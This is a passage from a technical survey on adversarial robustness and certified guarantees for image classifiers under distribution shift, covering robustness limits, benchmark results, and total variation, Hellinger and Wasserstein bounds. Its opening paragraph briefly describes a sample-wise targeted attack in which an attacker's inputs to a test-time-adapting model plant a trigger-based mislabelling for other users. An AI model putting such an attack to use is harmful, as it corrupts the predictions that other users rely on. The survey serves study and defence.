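Updating a model on incoming data gives attackers a new way to attack it. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) considers a shared service that adjusts its model to each batch of inputs. An attacker who supplies part of a batch can influence the predictions that other users receive. The attack aims to make the model assign a chosen label to inputs with a particular trigger, while predictions on other inputs look normal. Keeping the update method secret is a weak safeguard. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness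 of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) assumes that attackers know the method and the model's weights, and lack only the state of the random number generator.

Changing the model also weakens the earlier guarantees. A certificate applies only to the model version that produced it, and the same input may get a different label after an update. A developer would have to measure the error rate of each new version separately.

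## How robustness changes when the data change

A certificate for one input stays valid when the mix of inputs changes, but a classifier may have certificates for fewer of the new inputs and misclassify more of them. An operator wants to know how much of its robustness a deployed model will keep on new data, while a developer who can retrain wants to know how robust any model could be on those data. The answers can differ, since a model may do badly because it was trained on different data or because the new data limit how robust any model can be.

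### The same error rate but a different robust error

Suppose we apply a reversible rule T to every input, such as halving every pixel value. If h was the most accurate classifier for the original inputs, a classifier that undoes T and then applies h is equally accurate on the altered ones, so the lowest achievable error rate stays the same. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) points out that the lowest achievable robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, can change. Halving every pixel value also halves the distance between any two images, so a perturbation of size ε becomes twice as large relative to that distance.

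The main example uses inputs spread uniformly over a cube with d coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε. In one version of the problem, the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half. A classifier that checks this coordinate makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. The attacker can fool it only when the coordinate is within ε of one half, so its robust error is 2ε.

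In the other version, the label depends on whether the sum of all the coordinates exceeds d/2. Each label still fills half the cube, so a reversible rule can turn one version into the other, and the most accurate classifier again makes no errors. But the attacker can now combine many small changes, which shift the sum by up to dε. Ding and colleagues prove that the robust error of this classifier is at least

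1 − 1/(4dε²).

With ε = 0.1 and d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the robust error rises from 0.2 to at least 0.97. The true value is even higher. Almost no input is safe, because the attacker can move the sum by 78, while the sum has an average of 392 and a standard deviation of about 8.

The robust error of 0.97 is for the most accurate classifier, and other classifiers can be more robust. For example, a classifier that always returns the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its output, so its robust error is also 0.5. The example therefore shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict sharply on one distribution and only mildly on another, even if perfect accuracy is possible on both. The rule connecting the two versions is an abstract construction, unlike any ordinary image edit.

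### Retraining on altered images

To test milder changes, Ding and colleagues altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 while keeping the images recognisable. They smoothed the MNIST digits, which adds grey pixels around the strokes, and saturated the CIFAR-10 photographs, which pushes each colour value towards 0 or 1. For each version, they trained one network in the ordinary way and another on attacked images (adversarial training), then tested both on that version. The attacker could change each value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

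| Version of the data | Accuracy after ordinary training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pure black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed (level 5) | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed (level 8) | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, less saturated (level 1) | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (level 2) | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturated (level 4) | 93.8% | 64.0% |
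| CIFAR-10, saturated (level 16) | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, every value 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 79.7% |

Between the original CIFAR-10 images and saturation level 16, ordinary accuracy fell by 2 points and robust accuracy rose by 36. Brightening or darkening the photographs also changed robust accuracy considerably but barely affected ordinary accuracy. The same training method could therefore give different robustness on pictures from cameras with different settings.

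Black-and-white digits are easier to defend because every pixel is 0 or 1. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, rounding recovers the original image exactly, so a classifier can be as robust as it is accurate. The advantage also appears when robustness is proved rather than tested with attacks. Using a training method that produces provable bounds, Ding and colleagues obtained a provable robust error of 3.00% on black-and-white MNIST, compared with 37.70% on the original digits.

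The researchers could not fully explain the differences in robustness among the other versions. Saturated pixels lie at the edge of the allowed range, which leaves an attacker less room to change them, but letting the attack go outside that range lowered robust accuracy by at most 2 points. Distances between classes did not fully explain the differences either. After the researchers rescaled three versions of MNIST to have the same typical distance between classes, the share of predictions that attacks failed to change still varied: 91.3% on smoothed digits, 94.6% on the original digits and 98.6% on black-and-white ones.

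A dataset can also be harder to classify but easier to classify robustly. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, ordinary training gave 92.7% accuracy and adversarial training gave 65.3% robust accuracy. Reducing the pictures to outlines changed these figures to 88.3% and 86.6%.

Such experiments show what one training method achieved in 2019, which may be far below what the data allow. The network with 43.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images had 90.3% on its training images, which suggests that more data might help. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists a later network with 70.7% robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 under attacks of the same size.

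### Limits for data that fill the space

Some theorems apply to every accurate classifier, however its developers train it. They rely on concentration of measure, a property of certain high-dimensional distributions: if a region holds a substantial share of the probability, almost everything else lies close to it. For uniform data on a cube, Ding and colleagues state that if a region A has probability P(A) of at least one half, the points within Euclidean distance ε of A have probability at least

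Φ( Φ⁻¹(P(A)) + ε√(2π) ).

Suppose there are ten equally common labels and a classifier makes no errors. For any one label, the other nine fill 90% of the cube. With ε = 0.5, at least 99.44% of the cube is inside or within 0.5 of those nine regions, by the formula. At most 0.56% of the cube can therefore have the remaining label and be safe from attack. Across all ten labels, at most 5.6% of the cube is safe, so an attacker can succeed on at least 94% of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and two random points in a cube with that many coordinates are typically about 23 apart, so a change of 0.5 is small.

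Other researchers have proved related limits for different distributions. Justin Gilmer and co-authors studied points on two concentric spheres, and Ali Shafahi and co-authors studied data distributed over a sphere or cube without too much probability in any small region. Elvis Dohmatob extended the argument to a wider family of distributions that concentrate much as a Gaussian does.

These limits need not apply to real images. A uniformly random image looks like static, and recognisable digits occupy a negligible part of the cube. For a Euclidean distance of 0.3, the formula implies a robust error of at least 79% on uniform data. Yet the network trained on black-and-white MNIST has a provable robust error of 3.00% on its test set, against an attacker who can make any change within that distance and many larger ones. The theorem does not apply because black-and-white images lie at the corners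 of the cube, where any two distinct images differ by 1 in at least one pixel.

### Limits from overlapping classes

Classes that overlap or touch impose another limit. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a distribution. It is above zero when the same input can have different correct labels. For example, a photograph of an animal's back could show a cat or a dog.

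Robustness can be limited even if every label is certain. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, with one label up to 1 and another above it. The Bayes error is zero, but if an attacker can move an input by up to 0.1, even the best classifier fails on a stretch of length 0.2 around the boundary, which contains 10% of inputs. If no inputs fell within 0.1 of the boundary, the robust error could be zero.

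In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) use this idea to estimate a ceiling on certified accuracy for real data. They replace the label probabilities at each point with an average over its neighbourhood, and show that this averaging can only increase the Bayes error. They then use the averaged distribution to calculate the share of inputs on which robustness is impossible. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset with a known distribution, the calculated ceiling was 85.72%, and a trained network reached a certified accuracy of 84.24%.

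For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, their ceiling is 67.49%. They report that the best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and Melis and colleagues reached 65.1% in 2026, which is also below the ceiling. Accuracy measured with attacks has been higher than the ceiling. Another network by Melis and colleagues withstood attacks of this size on 72.4% of images, and Li and colleagues list 70.7% for changes four times as large. If 67.49% is a true ceiling, those attacks must have missed adversarial examples for several per cent of images.

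That is possible, but the ceiling is itself an uncertain estimate that depends on a model of the data. Nobody knows the distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a smooth bump of probability around each example. This works well in two dimensions but is much less reliable in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Some researchers also argue that the classes in real datasets are well separated, which would raise the ceiling. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled.

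### Testing a fixed model in a new domain

All these limits concern what a developer could achieve by training for a known distribution, but a deployed model may receive data its developers never saw. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested this with PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained smoothed classifiers on three styles and certified them on the fourth, holding out each style in turn. The average certified radius for pixel changes fell by only about 6% on average.

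This result is encouraging but may understate the loss. The average certified radius has a known bias towards large radii, and the curves behind the result use the best noise level at each radius, so there may be no single classifier that achieves a whole curve. When the same researchers trained on tissue images from four hospitals and tested on a fifth, certified accuracy dropped four times as much as on PACS.

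They also attacked adversarially trained networks, using changes of up to 2/255. Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy gives the share of correct predictions that remained correct under attack, which helps to distinguish lower ordinary accuracy from greater vulnerability to attack.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, familiar → unseen domain | Robust accuracy, familiar → unseen domain | Correct predictions that survived |
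|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (four artistic styles) | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| Camelyon17 (hospital tissue images) | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |

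In the first three datasets, most of the lost robust accuracy came from ordinary mistakes. At the new hospital, ordinary accuracy fell by only 4 points while robust accuracy fell by 22. This result is more worrying for an operator, because checking only ordinary accuracy would have missed most of the loss. On the wildlife images, the network made far more mistakes, and its remaining correct predictions lost most of their robustness.

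The visual difference between the new images and the training images is a poor predictor of how much robustness is lost. Photographs were the PACS style furthest from the other three by a standard measure of the difference between image collections, but robustness carried over best to them. For shifts in an object's position, the average certified radius was higher on photographs than on the training styles.

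### Fog, blur and noise

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, certified smoothed classifiers on images with 15 common kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. They grouped the damage by spatial frequency. High-frequency damage, such as grain, varies from one pixel to the next, while low-frequency damage, such as fog, varies slowly across the picture. These are the average certified radii for classifiers trained on noisy images in the usual way:

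| Dataset | Undamaged | All damage | High frequency | Middle | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |

The overall drop was 21% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on ImageNet, compared with 6% on PACS. Sun, Mehra and co-authors attribute the pattern to the Gaussian noise used in training. The noise is equally strong at every frequency, but natural images have very little high-frequency content, so training with it mainly makes a network tolerant of high-frequency changes. When they added single-frequency patterns to CIFAR-10 images, they also found the same weakness at middle and low frequencies.

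One proposed method trains on images altered across the whole range of frequencies and penalizes inconsistent predictions. On corrupted ImageNet images, it raised the average certified radius from 0.256 to 0.397. A simpler consistency penalty without the altered images reached 0.395, so the wider range of frequencies contributed little there. Even with the full method, corruption cut the average radius by nearly half, from 0.750 to 0.397.

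### Comparing hundreds of models

In the largest comparison, Li and colleagues tested 706 robust models on the same 15 kinds of damage and on eight alternative test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured robust accuracy with attacks, so the true values may be lower. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet for attackers limited by maximum change, and by 20 on CIFAR-10 for attackers limited by Euclidean distance. Fog and reduced contrast were again among the most harmful changes, lowering robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 30 and 32 points with a maximum-change attacker.

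Under many of these changes, a model's robust accuracy on the new data was a nearly linear function of its robust accuracy on the original test set. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) had already reported this pattern, but Li and colleagues note that the earlier evidence covered only three shifts and 39 models of similar design.

In Li and colleagues' main list, the robust accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and that of the least robust fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. The more robust model lost more points but kept a slightly larger share of its robustness, 63% compared with 58%. Progress on the original benchmark therefore carries over, but only in part. Li and colleagues extend the line for ImageNet to predict that existing methods could reach at most 43% robust accuracy under these changes.

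Individual models can fall far from the line. One training method, HAT, lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. It dropped from 22nd to 57th place when the ranking also included unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### Whether robust training helps with ordinary errors

Even if robustness only partly survives a change in the data, it might still reduce ordinary mistakes on the new data. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images have the same underlying cause, so progress on one should help with the other.

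The evidence mostly suggests that robustness to attacks does not help models handle natural changes in the data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared models by how far their accuracy on new data exceeded what their original accuracy predicted. This advantage was only weakly related to robustness to attacks or artificial damage. In Alhamoud and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy in every unseen domain, including a drop from 44.1% to 27.5% on the wildlife images.

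Using larger models and datasets seems to reduce sensitivity to new kinds of images without removing it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on damaged pictures, artistic versions and images covered by geometric patterns, with no limit on the size of the change. Its fitted formula predicts that such changes make 36% of correct predictions wrong for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so some of the improvement may come from model size. The study did not measure certified radii.

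### Predicting the loss in advance

Alhamoud and colleagues attacked the networks on five datasets. On four of them, the networks kept between 65% and 80% of their robust accuracy, but on the wildlife images they kept only about 7%. An operator who expected them to keep about three quarters would have been close on the first four datasets and far too optimistic on the wildlife images.

The straight-line pattern does not solve this problem. To draw the line for a particular change in the data, researchers must measure other models' robust accuracy on the changed data, which requires labelled examples. They can then use the line to estimate another model's robust accuracy. Until someone collects those examples, the operator does not know whether the new data will behave like PACS or like the wildlife images. A proof would need an explicit limit on how far the distribution can move.

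## Guarantees for every distribution near the tested one

An uncertainty set is a collection of distributions that a guarantee has to cover, usually all those within some distance of the test distribution D. For a set U, the worst-case error rate of a classifier f is

max err_Q(f), over all distributions Q in U.

If the deployment distribution belongs to U, an upper bound on this number is also an upper bound on the error rate in deployment.

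In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit this idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The field that followed looks for the decision that does best under the worst distribution in a set of possible distributions. Scarf's set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, and because these can differ greatly, it always includes implausible ones. In the 2010s researchers began to define the set by distance from a given distribution, with a single number, the radius, controlling its size.

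### What each distance counts as small

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of examples:

TV(D, Q) = max [ Q(A) − D(A) ], over all sets A of examples.

If the mix in the two-group example changes from 98% A and 2% B to 50% of each, and nothing changes within either group, the distance is 0.48. This is because the probability of group B rises from 0.02 to 0.50.

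The Hellinger distance H compares square roots of probabilities:

H² = 1 − Σ √( D(z) Q(z) ), summed over all examples z.

For the same change of mix, H² = 1 − (√0.49 + √0.01) = 0.2, so H is about 0.45. Both distances run from 0 to 1, and both equal 1 when no example can occur under both distributions.

The Wasserstein distance between D and Q is the smallest average distance that examples drawn from D must move for their distribution to become Q. For classifiers, researchers usually make the distance between two examples infinite if their labels differ, so that an example can move but must keep its label.

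| Change | Total variation | Hellinger | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix goes from 98% A, 2% B to half and half | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.48 × average distance moved from A to B |
| One pixel changes by 0.001 in every black-and-white image | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Entirely new images replace 1% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 × average distance to the new images |

A tiny change to every image is therefore the largest possible change by the first two measures and almost no change by the third. Some other measures are stricter still. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence exclude every distribution that gives positive probability to an example that has zero probability under the original distribution. Around a list of 10,000 test images, such a set contains only reweighted versions of that list.

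### How much the error rate can rise

Let E be the set of labelled examples that f gets wrong. The error rate on D is D(E), and the error rate on Q is Q(E). Total variation is the maximum of Q(A) − D(A) over all sets A, and E is one of those sets, so

err_Q(f) − err_D(f) = Q(E) − D(E) ≤ TV(D, Q).

In the two-group example, the error rate on an even mix is therefore at most 1.78% + 48% = 49.8%. The true rate is 20.5%. The bound is loose because it allows for every added example being an error and every removed example being correct, while the classifier mislabels only 40% of B. If it mislabelled all of B and none of A, the error rate would rise from 2% to 50%, which is exactly 48 points, so no better bound is possible from the distance alone.

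The argument works for any outcome scored as yes or no. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 69.2% on the test distribution, so by this argument it must be at least 21.2% on the even mix, where the actual figure is 50%.

Total variation is more useful when a small share of the inputs is new. Kuhn and colleagues describe Peter Huber's model from robust statistics, in which data come from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary contaminating one. If 3% of deployment inputs come from an untested source and the rest still follow D, the total variation distance is at most 0.03. The classifier's error rate then cannot exceed 4.8%, whatever the new inputs look like.

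Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derived a similar bound from the Hellinger distance. Write e for the error rate on D and h for the largest allowed value of H². If h is at most 1 − √e, then

err_Q(f) ≤ e + 2(1 − h) √( h(2 − h) ) √( e(1 − e) ) + h(2 − h)(1 − 2e).

The proof represents each distribution as a vector of the square roots of its probabilities, which has length 1. The cosine of the angle between the vectors for D and Q is 1 − H². Limiting this angle limits how much the error rate can differ between D and Q. With e = 1.78% and h = 0.2, the bound for the even mix is 49.2%, slightly better than the bound from total variation.

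The formula treats the classifier as a black box, so it applies to classifiers of any size or design. Weber and colleagues applied it to a large ImageNet network and to language classifiers, and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind at ImageNet's scale. They also generated 100,000 random mixes of classes for CIFAR-10 and for a set of Yelp reviews. The measured error rates all fell within the bounds, usually by a wide margin. Part of that margin is unavoidable, because a bound that uses only the Hellinger distance has to cover every shift of that size, not just changes in class frequencies.

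The bound was much tighter in another of their experiments, which used Coloured MNIST. In the training images, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red. The colours are swapped in the test images, so a classifier that learns colour instead of shape fails. Suppose it makes no errors on the original colours and mislabels every swapped image. If 10% of the images have swapped colours, H² is 1 − √0.9 and the formula gives exactly 10%, the true error rate.

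### From certificates for inputs to a guarantee for distributions

Robustness certificates give a guarantee for the Wasserstein distance. Suppose we move each example (x, y) drawn from D to (x′, y), keeping its label, so that the moved examples have the distribution Q. If the average distance between x and x′ is ρ, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction ρ/r of the examples move by r or more.

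If the classifier labels x correctly, has a certificate at radius r for it, and x moves by less than r, then the classifier also labels x′ correctly. The first two conditions hold together with probability CA(r), the certified accuracy. The last fails with probability at most ρ/r. Therefore

accuracy on Q ≥ CA(r) − ρ/r.

In the two-group example, CA(0.5) is 0.692. If examples move by 0.05 on average, accuracy on the new distribution is at least 0.692 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.592. The subtraction is necessary because an attacker can move one example in ten by 0.5, leave the others alone, and still keep the average at 0.05. If every example moves by less than r, accuracy is at least CA(r).

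The formula holds for every r, so the operator can look for the radius that gives the best guarantee. A larger r makes ρ/r smaller but also lowers certified accuracy. The table applies the formula to the certified accuracies that Hu and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, ignoring sampling error:

| Radius r | Certified accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy, ρ = 0.02 | Guaranteed accuracy, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
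| 0.14 | 81.7% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| 0.28 | 68.6% | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| 0.42 | 55.8% | 51.0% | 43.9% |

These guarantees are pessimistic. At r = 0.28, the formula counts an image certified only up to 0.27 as unprotected, although changing its label would still require moving it by at least 0.27. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove a general inequality that accounts for this partial protection. Applied to certificates, it replaces CA(r) with the average certified accuracy over all radii from 0 to r. For ρ = 0.05 and r = 0.28, this raises the guarantee from 50.7% to at least 57.3%.

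None of this helps when the mix of groups changes. In the two-group example, the simple formula guarantees some accuracy only if ρ is below 0.5 × 0.692 = 0.346. Going from 98% A to an even mix means turning 48% of all examples from members of A into members of B, so those examples could move by no more than 0.72 on average. Different kinds of image are usually much farther apart than that, and even the similar-looking 4 and 9 from MNIST mentioned earlier differ by 2.83. If the new mix also makes some labels more common, moving examples without changing their labels can't produce it, so the distance is infinite.

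A small group is also poorly protected when each group's share of the data stays the same. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which audits the fairness of classifiers under Wasserstein shifts, considers distributions in which each combination of group and label keeps its share of the data. The overall distance is then a weighted average of the distances within the groups. Group B has a weight of 2%, so an overall average of 0.05 allows the members of B to move by 2.5 on average if A stays still. The classifier could then be wrong on every member of B, and the guarantee of 59.2% would still be true.

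### Training for the worst nearby distribution

These bounds apply to a finished classifier. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, instead trained networks to do well on the worst distribution in a Wasserstein set. Finding that distribution is intractable for a deep network, so they replaced the fixed radius with a price. For each training example, an imagined attacker may move the input any distance but pays γ per unit of squared distance. The attacker therefore looks for the input x′ that maximises

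loss at x′ − γ × (distance from x to x′)².

If the loss curves gently and γ is large, the penalty outweighs the curvature and this expression has a single peak, which a computer can find by repeatedly stepping uphill. The network then trains on the input at the peak. The loss must have no sharp corners, so Sinha and colleagues used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, for which finding the worst input is NP-hard.

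The same calculation gives a certificate. For every distribution whose average squared distance from D is at most ρ, the expected loss is at most

γρ + average of the maximised expression over the training examples + an allowance for sampling error.

On MNIST, the networks had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images and resisted small attacks better than networks trained with the other methods compared. Training took five to ten times as long as usual.

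Sinha and colleagues claim only small to moderate robustness. A large γ penalizes movement heavily, so it protects only against small shifts. With a small γ, the expression loses its single peak and the guarantee no longer holds. Even at their chosen γ, the expression had the required shape for only 98% of the MNIST training images. They left the allowance for sampling error out of the certificates they plotted, and they warn that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use. The certificate also bounds the average loss rather than the error rate.

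Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with the certificate of Sinha and colleagues on artificial data and small networks. The certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew and loosened as the networks became larger, while the Hellinger bound barely depended on the network. But the data came from a mixture of Gaussians, which overlaps with a slightly moved copy of itself. On real images, a small movement can produce the maximum Hellinger distance, at which the Hellinger bound is vacuous.

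### Randomising the input

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) avoids conditions on the network by adding random noise to each input. The classifier labels a single noisy copy of the input, whereas randomized smoothing takes a vote over many. The classifier's accuracy on an example is the probability that this single label is correct.

Suppose an example moves by a distance d. The noise around the old position and the noise around the new one are two overlapping distributions, and for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ their total variation distance is

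ψ(d) = 2Φ( d/(2σ) ) − 1.

When an example moves a distance d, the chance of a correct guess changes by at most ψ(d), by the total variation bound. Different examples move by different distances, but ψ flattens as d grows, so the average of ψ(d) is never more than ψ of the average distance. Since the average distance is at most ρ, accuracy on the whole distribution falls by at most ψ(ρ).

With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, accuracy falls by at most 4 percentage points, compared with 10 in the calculation from certificates at radius 0.5. However, the 4-point fall is from the accuracy of a single noisy guess, which is usually lower than that of a vote over many. The method needs little computation because it certifies the whole distribution at once. With 100,000 samples, it took about 25 seconds, and the result held with 99.9% confidence.

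The noise can also act on properties other than pixel values. Kumar and colleagues randomised the colour balance of CIFAR-10 images and measured distance by the change in colour settings, where doubling the red channel counts as a distance of 1. With σ = 1, an average shift of 0.5, enough to multiply one channel by about 1.4, lowers accuracy by at most 20 points. Such a change is clearly visible and would be very large in pixel distance. In one version, the classifier receives only one randomly chosen colour channel, rescaled to a standard maximum. Changing the strength of the channels then has no effect, so the certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

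This guarantee covers only the chosen transformation. If that is a colour shift, an image that differs from the original in any other way, such as added fog, is at infinite distance from it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated changes, such as those in weather, facial expressions or user preferences.

### What happens to the labels

Movement-based guarantees depend on an assumption about labels that is easy to misstate. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, connect shift guarantees to network verification. Suppose a verifier shows that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L_f, and the loss changes by at most L_ℓ per unit of change in the output. Their main theorem then states that

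expected loss on Q ≤ expected loss on D + ρ × L_ℓ × L_f,

where ρ limits the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of inputs. They assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs may change but the label probabilities for each input stay the same.

The theorem can fail even under the assumption that the label rule stays the same. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 up to 0.5 and label 1 above it. A network that always outputs 0 has L_f = 0 and an error rate of 50%. If the inputs are then spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the label rule is unchanged and the Wasserstein distance is 0.25. The theorem's bound on the error rate is still 50%, but the true error rate is 100%. The proof fails because it compares the losses at two inputs using the first input's label probabilities for both, although the second input's may differ.

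The bound is correct if each example keeps its label as it moves. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume this in their worked numerical example, and the certificate bound above also requires it. Under covariate shift, however, the label depends on where the input ends up, so the two assumptions agree only if no example crosses a boundary between true labels. Gokavarapu and colleagues show that some assumption about labels is essential, because if all labels flip, the error rate can go from 0 to 100% even though the inputs have barely moved.

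### Who supplies the radius

Each of these guarantees gives a lower bound on accuracy that holds if the shift is smaller than ρ, but the proof does not show that the shift is that small.

Much of the literature on choosing a radius deals with sampling error rather than a shift between test and deployment. In the usual setting, the set is centred on the available data and has to contain the distribution that produced them. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the radius can then shrink to zero as the data accumulate. Collecting more test data does not reduce the shift between test and deployment. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds separate allowances for sampling error and for the shift, the second of which is an assumption.

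An operator who has inputs from deployment may not be able to measure the distance accurately. Weber and colleagues call estimating the Hellinger distance from data largely an open problem. The Wasserstein distance is easy to calculate for single numbers, where sorting both samples gives the best pairing, but in high dimensions the distance between samples can be far from the distance between the distributions. For example, if two samples of 10,000 points are both drawn uniformly from the cube with 3,072 coordinates described earlier, almost all pairs of points are about 23 apart, so the measured distance exceeds 20 even though the true distance is zero. Real images have more structure, which reduces the error but makes its size hard to know.

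In experiments, researchers can often avoid this difficulty because they create the shift themselves. In *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (2023), Kumar, Levine and colleagues either applied changes of a known size or measured how far an attack moved each test image and used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the average distance. Both methods require the original and altered versions of each image, but an operator sees only the inputs that arrive.

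Sometimes the distance is easy to measure, but the data used to measure it may then have a better use. If an operator can record the group of each deployment input and finds an even mix, the total variation bound gives an error rate of at most 49.8%. Reweighting the two groups' error rates to match that mix gives 20.5%, assuming that nothing has changed within either group. The next section covers methods of this kind.

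The alternative is to choose the radius by design, as engineers choose a load that a structure must bear. One way is to start from the accuracy the application needs. If the two-group classifier has to stay at least 50% accurate, the certificate formula allows an average movement of up to 0.5 × (0.692 − 0.5) = 0.096. If its error rate has to stay below 5%, the shift can be at most about 0.03 in total variation. The operator can then ask whether the expected changes are that small, which is a more definite question than whether the model is robust.

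Knowing the direction of a change can make a design radius more useful. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) studies how to apply a treatment effect measured in one population to another for which no data exist. Its method calculates an interval that must contain the effect for every population in a declared set. In some tests, the general interval was vacuous, but one that used a declared sign and size for the expected change was still informative. On the paper's benchmarks, the intervals contained the true effect when the radius was large enough to cover the true shift. For a population nobody has studied, an investigator would have to guess that radius.

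The most serious objection is that real shifts may lie outside every set small enough to give a useful guarantee. The total variation distance between two distributions is at least as large as the change in a model's error rate between them. On the wildlife images described earlier, ordinary accuracy fell by 44 points in unseen places, so a set that covered the shift would need a radius of at least about 0.44. Even for a model with a 2% error rate on familiar images, such a set could guarantee only an error rate below about 46%. The true distance was probably close to 1, because photographs from a new camera show backgrounds that the earlier photographs don't.

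Pixel distance has the same problem with everyday changes, because small changes to every pixel add up. A passing cloud could easily move a CIFAR-10 image by more than a certified radius of 0.5. The guarantees are more plausible when someone understands the source of the change and can limit its size, as with a known colour adjustment or a small share of inputs from a new supplier. For fog, new hospitals or new cameras, nobody has shown how to choose a radius large enough to contain the shift and small enough to guarantee useful accuracy.

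## Guarantees that use unlabelled data from deployment

Operators of a deployed classifier usually have many inputs and few labels. For example, a hospital collects scans every day, but a doctor has to read each one before anyone knows whether the classifier was right. An operator can use unlabelled inputs to see how the mix of inputs has changed, and so rely less on a guessed uncertainty set. Without labels, the operator still can't tell whether the classifier is right about the new inputs, so the guarantees below also need an assumption about the labels.

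### A bound on the error rate in deployment

Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. The developer has labelled examples from one distribution, D, and unlabelled inputs from another, Q. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a standard bound for problems with two labels. It concerns a class H of classifiers, such as all those with a straight-line boundary, and it holds for every f in H:

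err_Q(f) ≤ err_D(f) + disc(D, Q) + λ.

The first term is the error rate on D, which a test set can bound. The second, the discrepancy, compares how often two classifiers in H disagree on Q with how often they disagree on D, and takes the largest difference over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of err_D(g) + err_Q(g) over all classifiers g in H, so it is small only if some classifier in H does well on both distributions.

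To prove the bound, let g be the best joint classifier, the one that achieves λ. If f is wrong about an input from Q, then either g is wrong too or f and g disagree, so err_Q(f) is at most err_Q(g) plus the rate at which f and g disagree on Q. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on D by at most disc(D, Q). On D, f and g can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most err_D(f) + err_D(g) of the time. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

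The discrepancy is never larger than the total variation distance, because it considers only the sets of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree. Unlike total variation, it can also be estimated from unlabelled samples. With m inputs from each distribution and a class of VC dimension d, the allowance for sampling error is

4 √( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

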